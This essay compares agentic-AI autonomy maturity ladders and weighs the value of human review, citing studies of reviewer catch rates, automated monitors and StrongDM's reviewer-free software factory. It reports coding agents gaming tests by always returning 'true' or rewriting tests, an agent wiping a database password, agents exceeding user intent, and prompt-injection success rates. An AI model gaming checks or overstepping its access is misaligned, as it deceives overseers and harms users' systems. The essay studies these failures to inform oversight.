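### Microsoft rewards control, and autonomy too

Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* is the closest of the eight to CMMI. Microsoft bases it on the original CMM and numbers its levels from 100 to 500. The first three levels use the CMM's names, Initial, Repeatable and Defined, and the last two are called Capable and Efficient. A company rates itself separately in five areas, which Microsoft calls pillars.

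In Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, which covers governance and security, a higher level means more control, so a company could reach the top in this area while its clerks still approve every refund. At level 100, agents run without formal oversight and nobody clearly owns them. At level 300, the company has a central register of agents, logs their actions and classifies them by purpose, importance and autonomy. At level 400, a council from several departments reviews how agents behave, and the most important agents face the strictest controls. Microsoft also warns companies at this level against automating so much of their governance that the systems become hard to understand.

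A company that has good reasons to keep a process manual would do worse in Microsoft's *Pillar 2*, which covers business strategy. At level 100, the lowest, people do the work by hand. At level 300, agents take part in the work while people concentrate on judgment and exceptions. At level 500, agents run the core processes and handle exceptions too. Microsoft says people still provide "sophisticated human oversight" at this level, but the level description doesn't specify what they check. The company's manual process would therefore get the lowest rating, however carefully the company runs it.

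Microsoft differs from Cisco less than its borrowing from the CMM suggests. It wants both more autonomy and more control, and advises companies to increase autonomy only where processes are well defined and governance is mature. Microsoft's *Pillar 5* likewise describes the top level as an "agent-first enterprise" whose employees know when to use their own judgment.

Microsoft's best safeguard is its advice not to combine the five ratings. If a company is at level 500 in business strategy and 200 in governance, a respectable average of 350 would hide the fact that its agents have far more freedom than its controls can support. The ladder in *The CASE Framework* is stricter on this point. To be at level 3, a company must measure and report how much supervision its people can provide.

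### Full autonomy as the summit

Cisco compares its agent levels with those for self-driving cars. Level 1 agents follow fixed rules, and level 2 agents use machine learning for specific tasks. At level 3, language models plan and carry out well-defined work, and Cisco placed most agents there when it wrote the page. Level 4 agents work mostly by themselves but still need a human in the loop. At level 5, agents work "without human intervention" and have original ideas, personality and emotions.

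In this ladder, Cisco treats human involvement as a sign that the technology isn't finished. The top level combines great ability with complete freedom, which leaves no place for an agent that excels at solving new problems but needs human approval before it spends money. Cisco warns that the consequences at level 5 could be catastrophic without guardrails, and it recommends continuous monitoring. But the guardrails it describes at that level adjust themselves, and it doesn't explain who would notice if they adjusted badly.

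Other vendors mostly tell customers that they are behind. Airtable's *Human-agent collaboration maturity framework* offers "One progression" and reports that 56% of organizations are "stuck" in the bottom two tiers. "Stuck" implies that all of these organizations are trying to move up, but some may have decided that they didn't need the higher tiers.

### Five roles for one user

Feng and colleagues reject the assumption behind these ladders, that an agent should get more autonomy as it becomes more capable. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and argue that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent." In their example, one agent gets the same request at every level, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

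| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports | The agent acts only when asked or approved |
| 2 Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the tasks | The user can take over at any point |
| 3 Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore | The user can give detailed feedback, not just approval |
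| 4 Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login page | The user approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking |
| 5 Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user has an emergency off switch |

The role names can mislead, because an "approver" at level 4 approves far less than an "operator" at level 1 and mostly does what earlier sections call exception handling. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent sends. They also doubt that an agent can always tell which of its actions are consequential.

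They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they give are work so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse, and closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to act on its intentions, including the tools available to it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day unsupervised, and less than an agent that has access to many systems but keeps asking its user for advice. An autonomy level alone therefore doesn't show how much damage an agent could do.

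A developer could give a weak agent full autonomy, but would probably regret it unless the task is simple.

### Certificates with a ceiling

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, the developer would give a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Because the certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

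Certifying an agent's maximum level reverses the incentive in a CMMI appraisal, where a company tries to prove that it has reached a level. The agent's developer has to prove that the agent won't exceed its certified level. A customer could require agents certified for level 3 at most, and a vendor would gain nothing by exaggerating the agent's independence.

The proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone and rate it at level 5 if it did well enough. Otherwise, the user would help a little more in each round until the agent succeeded, and the amount of help would determine the level. But an agent that never consults a person, and has nothing in its design that makes it do so, could still get a low autonomy level because its work was too poor to pass the first round.

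A certificate also wouldn't measure the user's attention. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one easy approval.

Other researchers have since used autonomy levels to decide where agents need stricter controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and requires stricter governance at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them for regulated industries and treats the levels as safety controls that determine where a person checks the work. It considers separately whether an action can be undone, since approving a payment doesn't make it reversible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates how much accountability a company will accept for an agent, rather than the agent's ability.

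*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the automation level of each type of research task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Each of these proposals applies more scrutiny at higher levels, much as the Pentagon's weapons directive requires extra review for most autonomous weapons.

### From autocomplete to the dark factory

Programmers have gone further than most in removing human review, and Shapiro's ladder is the best-known description of how they have done it. The table combines the summary by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, with Phoenix's paraphrase in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

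| Level | Shapiro's name for it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes code and decides whether to accept each suggestion |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small tasks and reviews the results |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews the AI's code full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Writes specifications, leaves, and later checks whether the tests pass |
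| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; the code is a black box |

On this ladder, review takes up more and more of the person's time until level 3, where it is the whole job, and then largely disappears at level 4. The last level is named after a factory where robots work with the lights off. Shapiro describes it as a place where humans are "neither needed nor welcome".

In *The Five Levels*, as the site Werd.io quotes it, Shapiro reports that dozens of companies have each "moved through five clear tiers of automation". That can't be literally true of the top level, because Shapiro knew only a handful of people working that way, all in teams of fewer than five. The lower levels may well record what many companies did, but the top level describes a few small teams whose way of working, Shapiro predicts, "will likely be our future".

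Security researchers describe similar steps without ranking them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) defines its levels by what an agent can do without permission and what a person still approves. At its level 3, the agent starts to act instead of only proposing code, so a flaw can damage the programmer's own machine. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone sees it. A team moving up would learn from this ladder which new protection it needs, while Shapiro's would mainly show that the team had advanced.

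*Fragments* (2026), a column on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a researcher who found that programmers were shifting from creating software to verifying it. The researcher calls directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work". This verification differs from ordinary code review and testing, so a ladder based only on who reads the code would leave out much of it.

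Phoenix argues that a level belongs to a repository, the store of code for one project, rather than to the programmer or the AI model. If so, a team with excellent tests for one product and poor tests for another should work at a different level on each. Much of the advice based on the ladder is less careful. Nate's Newsletter's *The dark factory is real, most developers are getting slower* offers "5 prompts to get from level 2 to 5", and another newsletter is called The Level 5 Engineer. Consultants have written about the subject too. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* cites *The Dark Software Factory* by BCG Platinion and a maturity model from the company ELEKS that runs from traditional to autonomous development.

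### Yegge's single scale

Yegge, a former engineer at Amazon and Google, published an eight-stage ladder around the start of 2026 to introduce Gas Town, a program for running many coding agents at once. At stage 2, an agent asks permission before it uses a tool. At stage 3, the programmer trusts the agent more and turns off the permission requests. By stage 5, changes to the code scroll past, and Yegge writes, "You may or may not look at them." The programmer runs three to five agents at stage 6 and at least ten at stage 7, then builds software to manage them at stage 8.

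The scale combines several changes that don't have to go together. Up to stage 5, the agent gets more freedom and the person checks less, while the later stages mainly add agents. A programmer who manages ten agents, limits their permissions and tests everything they produce would rank above one who runs a single agent without any checks, but only because of the number of agents.

In O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, Yegge compares programmers who read their code to a Formula One driver who has parked to look at the engine while everyone else races past. Yet in July 2025 Yegge had described giving an agent access to live systems, where it promptly wiped a database password. Willison records that Yegge then called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" unless a person accepts the risk to their code and systems. Stage 3 of the scale is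 turning off those checks, and its description doesn't include the warning.

In August 2026, Yegge wrote that Gas Town had "effectively burned down" after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The new model kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of starting real work, and Yegge had only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town. This is one person's experiment, but it suggests that a programmer who reaches the top stage may not stay there when the model changes.

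### StrongDM removes the reviewers

The most detailed account of a dark factory comes from StrongDM, a company whose software controls which employees can use which computer systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, sets out two rules for its three-person AI team: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has "room for improvement".

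The team's agents soon found ways to cheat. Asked to make a test pass, an agent could write a function that always returned "true". It could also rewrite the test to suit the code. The team therefore replaced ordinary tests and human review with three things:

- Scenarios: descriptions of how a user would complete a task from beginning to end. The team often stores these outside the code, where the agents that write the software can't tailor their work to them.
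- Satisfaction: the share of all test runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can make this judgment.
- Digital twins: imitations of the outside services that StrongDM's product works with, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them without disrupting the real services.

A high satisfaction score can hide serious faults. Suppose agents run 100 scenarios 50 times each, and the language model approves 4,850 of the 5,000 runs, for a score of 97%. The 150 failures may be spread over many scenarios, or three scenarios may fail every time. If one of those three is withdrawing a dismissed employee's access, the product has a dangerous security flaw. People can find such a flaw without reading any code, but only if they look at the individual scenarios.

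The twins are easier to trust than StrongDM's own product, which has no original to compare it with. According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the agents built each twin from the service's public documentation, and the team checked it for compatibility with widely used software that connects to the real service. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) identifies the lack of something to compare against as a general obstacle. It calls the dark factory a "north-star" but finds that recent successes relied on an existing application to copy or a complete formal specification, and most new software has neither.

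### The factory came before the ladder

McCarthy cites Shapiro's levels, so it might seem that StrongDM was trying to reach level 5. The dates rule that out:

- October 2024: Anthropic released a revised Claude 3.5 model. McCarthy credits it with making long programming tasks accumulate correct work instead of errors.
- July 14, 2025: StrongDM's AI team began. In its first hour, it wrote a charter that included the words "Hands off!"
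- October 2025: Willison visited and saw working demonstrations of the digital twins and the simulated testers.
- January 2026: Shapiro published the levels.
- February 6, 2026: McCarthy published StrongDM's account and cited Shapiro in a footnote, as one of several people with similar convictions.

Better technology prompted StrongDM's team to try working without reviewers, and the ladder named the practice afterwards. But the case doesn't show that cost and technology made the change inevitable. McCarthy calls the original rule a hunch and an experiment, and the team adopted it before knowing how to check the results. The team also used a slogan to question why a person was doing something the model should do instead. StrongDM regarded human work as something to eliminate without needing a ladder, but its footnote shows how a team can later cite one to support such a decision.

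### What Willison saw

Willison asks how a ban on human review could be sensible when language models make such inhuman mistakes, and finds it striking that the team was building security software. But Willison also found the demonstrations convincing. Some of the team had more than 20 years' experience with systems that had to be reliable, and much of their agents' work went into proving that the software worked. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

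Willison's main reservation is cost. At $1,000 a day, each engineer would use about $20,000 of AI services a month, or $60,000 for the team of three. Willison managed with a $200-a-month subscription, though he didn't have agents testing software around the clock. AI prices have fallen quickly since then, so cost is probably a weaker objection now than the uncertainty about what the tests miss.

Willison, an experienced programmer, wrote this favorable report after visiting as an invited guest. He could judge whether the demonstrations worked, but the visit couldn't show him how often the software fails for customers.

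### Who answers for code that nobody read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* accepts that code from such a factory may be better than code written by people, but objects that when the code fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it. If the same kind of AI writes and judges the software, it may miss the same fault both times. Human review is useful partly because different people usually make different mistakes.

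The article identifies three gaps in accountability. If an access system fails because of an error that no person saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable. A seller could truthfully tell a customer that agents tested the product and it passed the satisfaction threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. And software contracts still contain the broad disclaimers that companies used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

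The problem with contracts is partly an old one, because those disclaimers also protected sellers from the consequences of badly reviewed human-written code. Having a reviewer never guaranteed that someone would pay for the damage. The article also overstates its case when it claims that no human wrote the tests, since it describes the engineers designing scenarios and watching the scores. If StrongDM's engineers choose the scenarios, they are responsible for what those scenarios leave out. A seller could accept that responsibility with a warranty based on its tests, but the article reports that nobody had done so, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk.

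### What has happened since

McCarthy gives no defect rate, no record of security incidents and no comparison with reviewed code, so it's unclear from the account whether the scenarios adequately replace human review. The team has publicly released some of its work, including a program of about 32,000 lines that stores AI conversation histories.

Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, announced on January 15, three weeks before McCarthy's account appeared, that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. It completed the purchase on March 5. The timing makes it unwise to treat the sale as a judgment of the factory, and the announcements give StrongDM's access controls as the reason for the purchase.

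Other companies have built software factories, but comparable results are scarce. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites accounts from Uber and the software company Ona, but keeps its own case records confidential. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests how well AI reviewers find bugs, which is more useful than assuming that software factories should eventually run without human review.

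In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) explain why companies might want to automate review whether or not they follow a ladder. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, find that AI greatly speeds up coding but has only a limited effect on software development as a whole. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent coding. If agents code ten times faster, coding takes 3 hours, but the feature still takes 73. Any large further saving has to come from the other work, including review. Pavlenko and colleagues are building a software factory that speeds up the whole process.

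StrongDM's new owner, Delinea, sells a system that puts a person back at the end of the process. The system, offered with Yubico, a maker of physical security keys, gives AI software factories "human-gated deployment". A named person uses a key to authorize consequential actions, and the system records who it was. The product doesn't show that StrongDM's own team has changed its rules, and a person could approve a release without reading any of it. But if something went wrong, a customer could find out who had authorized the action.

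## When removing a human check improves results and when it does not

An approval like the one in Delinea's system prevents a faulty release only if the reviewer notices the fault. If reviewers rarely notice faults, a company that drops their approval as it moves to a higher maturity level may lose very little, and its results may even improve.

### The case for dropping a check

Even when human checks work, they cost money, take staff time, keep customers waiting, and sometimes block correct actions. A reviewer may overrule a machine whose judgment is better. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on human oversight that exists mostly in name, cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where the AI did not outperform people. Those studies predate today's agents,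 but the pattern suggests that adding a person helps less as the AI improves.

Good AI may also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had higher-quality AI, a case of "falling asleep at the wheel".

A weak check can also hide who is responsible. Suppose a clerk has to approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. When a bad refund goes out, the company can point to the clerk's approval, even though the managers who set the workload made careful review impossible. Without the clerk, those managers would have to answer for the agent.

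The clerk would still meet a typical definition of a human in the loop, which *Humanwashing* calls too vague to mean anything in practice. But removing the clerk would not by itself solve the problem. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) examined five cases in which the law tried to protect something by simply adding a person to the loop or removing one, and found that this tended to backfire.

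### What one check is worth

A company can estimate what it gains by having a person check one action:

value of the check = pcL − (1 − p)fD − R

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each uncaught error. The reviewer also rejects a share f of the correct actions, at a cost of D each, and every review costs R. The first term is the loss that the check prevents, and the other two are its costs.

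The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on these assumptions: the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct actions, each wrong rejection costs $100, and each review costs $8.

| Agent's work | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented | Wrongful rejections | Review | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1% | $5,000 | $30.00 | $1.98 | $8.00 | +$20.02 |
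| Refunds, with a better agent | 0.1% | $5,000 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | −$7.00 |
| Supplier payments, with the better agent | 0.1% | $500,000 | $300.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | +$290.00 |

With the better agent, checking a refund loses about $7 instead of gaining about $20. Even a perfect reviewer would not be worth keeping, because errors now cost an average of only $5 per refund and the review costs $8. Yet the same agent, with the same error rate, needs a check when it pays suppliers. The right amount of human involvement therefore depends on more than reliability, and a single autonomy level for this agent would be wrong for one of its two jobs.

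The loss also depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. If it recovers 90% of each mistaken refund, the loss in the first row falls to $500, and the company loses about $7 by keeping the check, even with the less reliable agent. So making payments easier to reverse can be a better investment than hiring reviewers.

The formula uses averages, so it undervalues a check against a single loss that would ruin the company. A company might also leave harm to its customers out of the calculation. It also needs to know p, and often does only because someone has been checking. If it ends all reviews, it may not notice if the error rate goes back up to 1%, for instance after the vendor changes the model. Auditing a random 5% of refunds would cost about 40 cents per refund and keep the estimate of p current, though auditors would find each error only after the refund had been paid.

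### How many errors reviewers catch

The invented catch rate of 60% may be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for permission before it ran commands, and once per session the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these dangerous requests (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

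If the reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, the check in the first row of the table would lose about $3 per refund. The reviewer would have to catch about 20% to break even. For the supplier payments, though, a reviewer with the same 13.6% catch rate would be worth about $58 per payment.

The experiment also suggests how much a person adds to an automated check. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. A company with a good automated check should therefore count only the errors it misses in the formula and not assume that people will catch many of them.

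Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Programmers may be more careful with their employer's systems, though Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

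Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these misses, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to running systems.

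In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), university researchers Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found a higher catch rate under different conditions. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automated checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. At that rate, the check in the first row of the table would gain about $10.

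The participants were poor judges of their own reviews. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who called themselves advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to estimate its catch rate, or on their experience with agents to choose good reviewers. It would do better to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

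Clearer displays are an obvious remedy, and the Defense Science Board recommended them for drones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested the idea on an agent that uses a web browser. They first watched 12 people work with the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

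The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. With the new display, they took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer instead of 271. But their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which is too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The new display marked requirements with green check marks, even where the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met them.

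*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports a similarly mixed result in complex systems. Showing people what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but the benefit did not appear in a later experiment with automation that carried out procedures. AI agents are more like the second kind.

### Asking people less often

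Reviewers also get worse as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. So the catch rate in the formula depends partly on how many other actions the company sends to the same reviewer.

More human checking can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety is greatest when the reviewer sees only some of the agent's actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who has to check all 1,000 catches only 10% of the dangerous actions, which is one. If a filter instead sends the reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is alert enough to catch 60% of those eight, or about five. The filter removes 95% of the human approvals,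 and about four more dangerous actions are stopped each day.

Tired reviewers may also turn the check off themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the files. The reports can't show how often unsupervised agents cause damage, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

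People seem to engage more when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe and just not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Still, the gap suggests that users can give more thought to one plan than to fifty separate commands.

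Several companies already divide their reviewers' attention this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Exception handling like this works only if the system recognizes the dangerous cases.

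Reminding reviewers that agents make mistakes may help only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but if the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people relax.

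### When people have to take over

A company that drops approvals usually still expects staff to step in when something goes wrong. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be replacing approval with monitoring, though the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

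Research on older forms of automation gives reason to doubt that people can easily take over when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. They named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

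For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results and calculated how well the rankings agreed, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for the opposite order. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation usually helped. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, the average was −0.34, so performance tended to fall as automation increased. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall. Because the method uses rankings, it shows how consistent the effects were but not how large.

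The loss after a breakdown was most consistent when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do, with an average of −0.90, although few experiments tested this. The same change moves a network up TM Forum's ladder. If the finding holds for telecom networks, engineers at level 4 would be less prepared for a breakdown than those at level 2, who still make the decisions.

However, the finding may not apply to trained staff. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators and found little sign of the trade-off across these five experiments. But only one of the five measured how people performed after taking over, and it showed no effect, so this is weak evidence either way.

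*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their awareness of the situation improved.

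Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the support system never did, so the operators could still rely on the system. They also object that the study did not measure routine performance and that eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference. The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop were consistent with the trade-off.

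The point about the valve matters most for AI agents, because when an agent pays a false claim, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment didn't test that. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students' results can't show how much experienced staff would lose, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for complex workplaces. Until someone settles it, a company that relies on staff to take over from an agent should have them practice with the agent switched off and measure how well they do.

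Reviewers may also lose the skills that review requires if they don't practice them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the critical thinking and expertise of the people who oversee it, and that beginners may never acquire them. If so, a company that measures a 60% catch rate this year can't assume the rate will hold in three years, even if nothing else changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the agent's work. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI or from people's own accounts, so it doesn't establish how quickly reviewers of agents lose skill.

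### Replacing a check or only removing it

Monitoring works only if the person has time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in people's dealings with AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but people had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Sometimes the agent acted faster than anyone could react, and sometimes it completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. An approval step would have given people a chance to stop these failures, though reviewers would probably have missed some. The collection contains no cases in which an approval prevented harm, so it can't show how many failures a company avoids by keeping an approval step.

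A company that drops human approval can replace it with another check, as StrongDM did with its hidden scenarios, or with nothing, and the difference can be large. For Anthropic, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks, ten times each, in which an agent encountered hidden instructions to do something harmful. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attempts succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic's newest models at the time resisted almost every attempt even without a reviewer, so adding one made little difference to their risk from these attacks.

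## Whether ladders change what adopters do

A company might stop requiring human approval because a ladder ranks that as progress, or because its reviewers cost more than they saved. It would reach the same level either way, so its level doesn't show whether the ladder influenced the decision.

### Recording, justifying and causing

A ladder may only record a change already under way. If so, companies should have begun the change before anyone published the levels, and companies that have never seen the ladder should be making the same change. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* is a partial example. At level 2, a programmer gives an agent a limited task and stays near enough to interrupt. Osmani calls this the "center of gravity" of software engineering, which describes current practice, but the ladder also includes higher levels.

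A ladder may also help managers justify a change they have already decided they want, perhaps in a presentation to the board. In that case, the ladder helped cause the change only if the board would have refused without it. Minutes and interviews can help to establish this, but people are often unsure what persuaded them.

To show that a ladder causes companies to give up oversight, researchers would need to compare companies that use the ladder with similar companies that have the same technology and costs but don't use it. Without such a comparison, they can look for behavior that makes sense only as a way to raise a score.

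### Where the pressure could come from

The numbered levels of a maturity model suggest what to do next. In *Maturity Model* (2014), the software writer Martin Fowler considers this the models' main benefit, because a team at level 2 knows to work on level 3 before level 4. But Fowler also quotes a colleague, Jason Yip, who objects that the levels usually run from easy to hard, which may be a poor order for learning. For example, a company with a new refund agent might most need people who can audit the agent's payments, even if the next level on its ladder gives the agent more freedom.

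Levels also invite comparison with rivals. Fowler says certification spoiled the CMM because companies wanted a higher level than their competitors. He advises assessors never to publish a level outside the group they are working with. TM Forum's validation service does the opposite. Airtable's claim that most organizations are "stuck" in the bottom tiers also encourages companies to compare themselves with others.

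Adopters probably face the most pressure when a buyer or a manager requires a certain level. In the preface to Felch's dissertation, *Rethinking Business Process Maturity Models* (2024), supervisor Eric Sucky notes that customers in the car industry commonly expect new suppliers to have a minimum maturity level. A supplier that wants the contract can comply without believing in the model.

Pressure to raise a maturity score can increase or reduce oversight, depending on what the score counts. The buyers who demanded CMM level 3 were asking for more checks. But an operator under pressure to raise its TM Forum score has a reason to drop useful approvals as well as useless ones.

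### What rankings did to law schools

Reactivity is the tendency of people and organizations to change their behavior because someone is measuring or ranking them. The 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines this tendency in law schools ranked by the magazine U.S. News & World Report, which combines reputation surveys, admission test scores, graduates' employment and other figures into a single rank. Espeland and Sauder interviewed law-school staff about how the rankings affected their work.

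They describe two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In the first, two schools may be almost equally good, but if one ranks ten places lower, strong applicants choose the other, and a real difference develops. Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trains lawyers for rural counties and one that trains corporate lawyers are ranked 60th and 40th on that scale, and what makes each school different doesn't count toward its rank. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) returns to these ideas and discusses what they could mean for people who have to deal with rankings.

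The schools changed how they spent money and whom they admitted. Some put more into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants who needed financial help. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programs, because the magazine at the time counted only full-time students' scores. Some gave their own graduates short-term jobs so that the graduates would count as employed.

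The part-time programs and short-term jobs are good evidence that the rankings changed what schools did, even without unranked schools for comparison, because they fit the details of the magazine's formula so closely. Researchers could look for similar behavior among companies that use ladders. If a company removed an approval step shortly before an assessment and restored it afterwards, cheaper technology wouldn't explain the timing.

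However, law schools can't leave the rankings, and applicants read them every year. Many agent ladders are pages on a vendor's website, and a company that assesses itself on one doesn't have to tell anyone the result. These ladders should put much less pressure on companies, unless customers or senior managers start to ask for a level.

### Level envy

A company can also pursue a level that nobody outside will see. Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, used the term "level envy" for companies that pursue a higher level in place of the improvements it is supposed to represent. Bach's employer, the software company Borland, reviewed its finished projects to learn from its mistakes. Bach considered these reviews a form of defect prevention, which the CMM places at level 5. Borland was at level 1, so if its managers had followed the levels in order, they would have put off this useful habit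 until the company reached level 4.

Bach thought the problem was built into the model's structure, though the SEI had recognized it and tried to correct it. Bill Curtis, who co-wrote the CMM, replied to Bach in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He attributes several criticisms to misconceptions and admits that he shared some of them when he first read Humphrey's description of the levels. This defends Humphrey's description but also supports Bach's argument, because if a future author of the model could misread it, busy managers probably will too.

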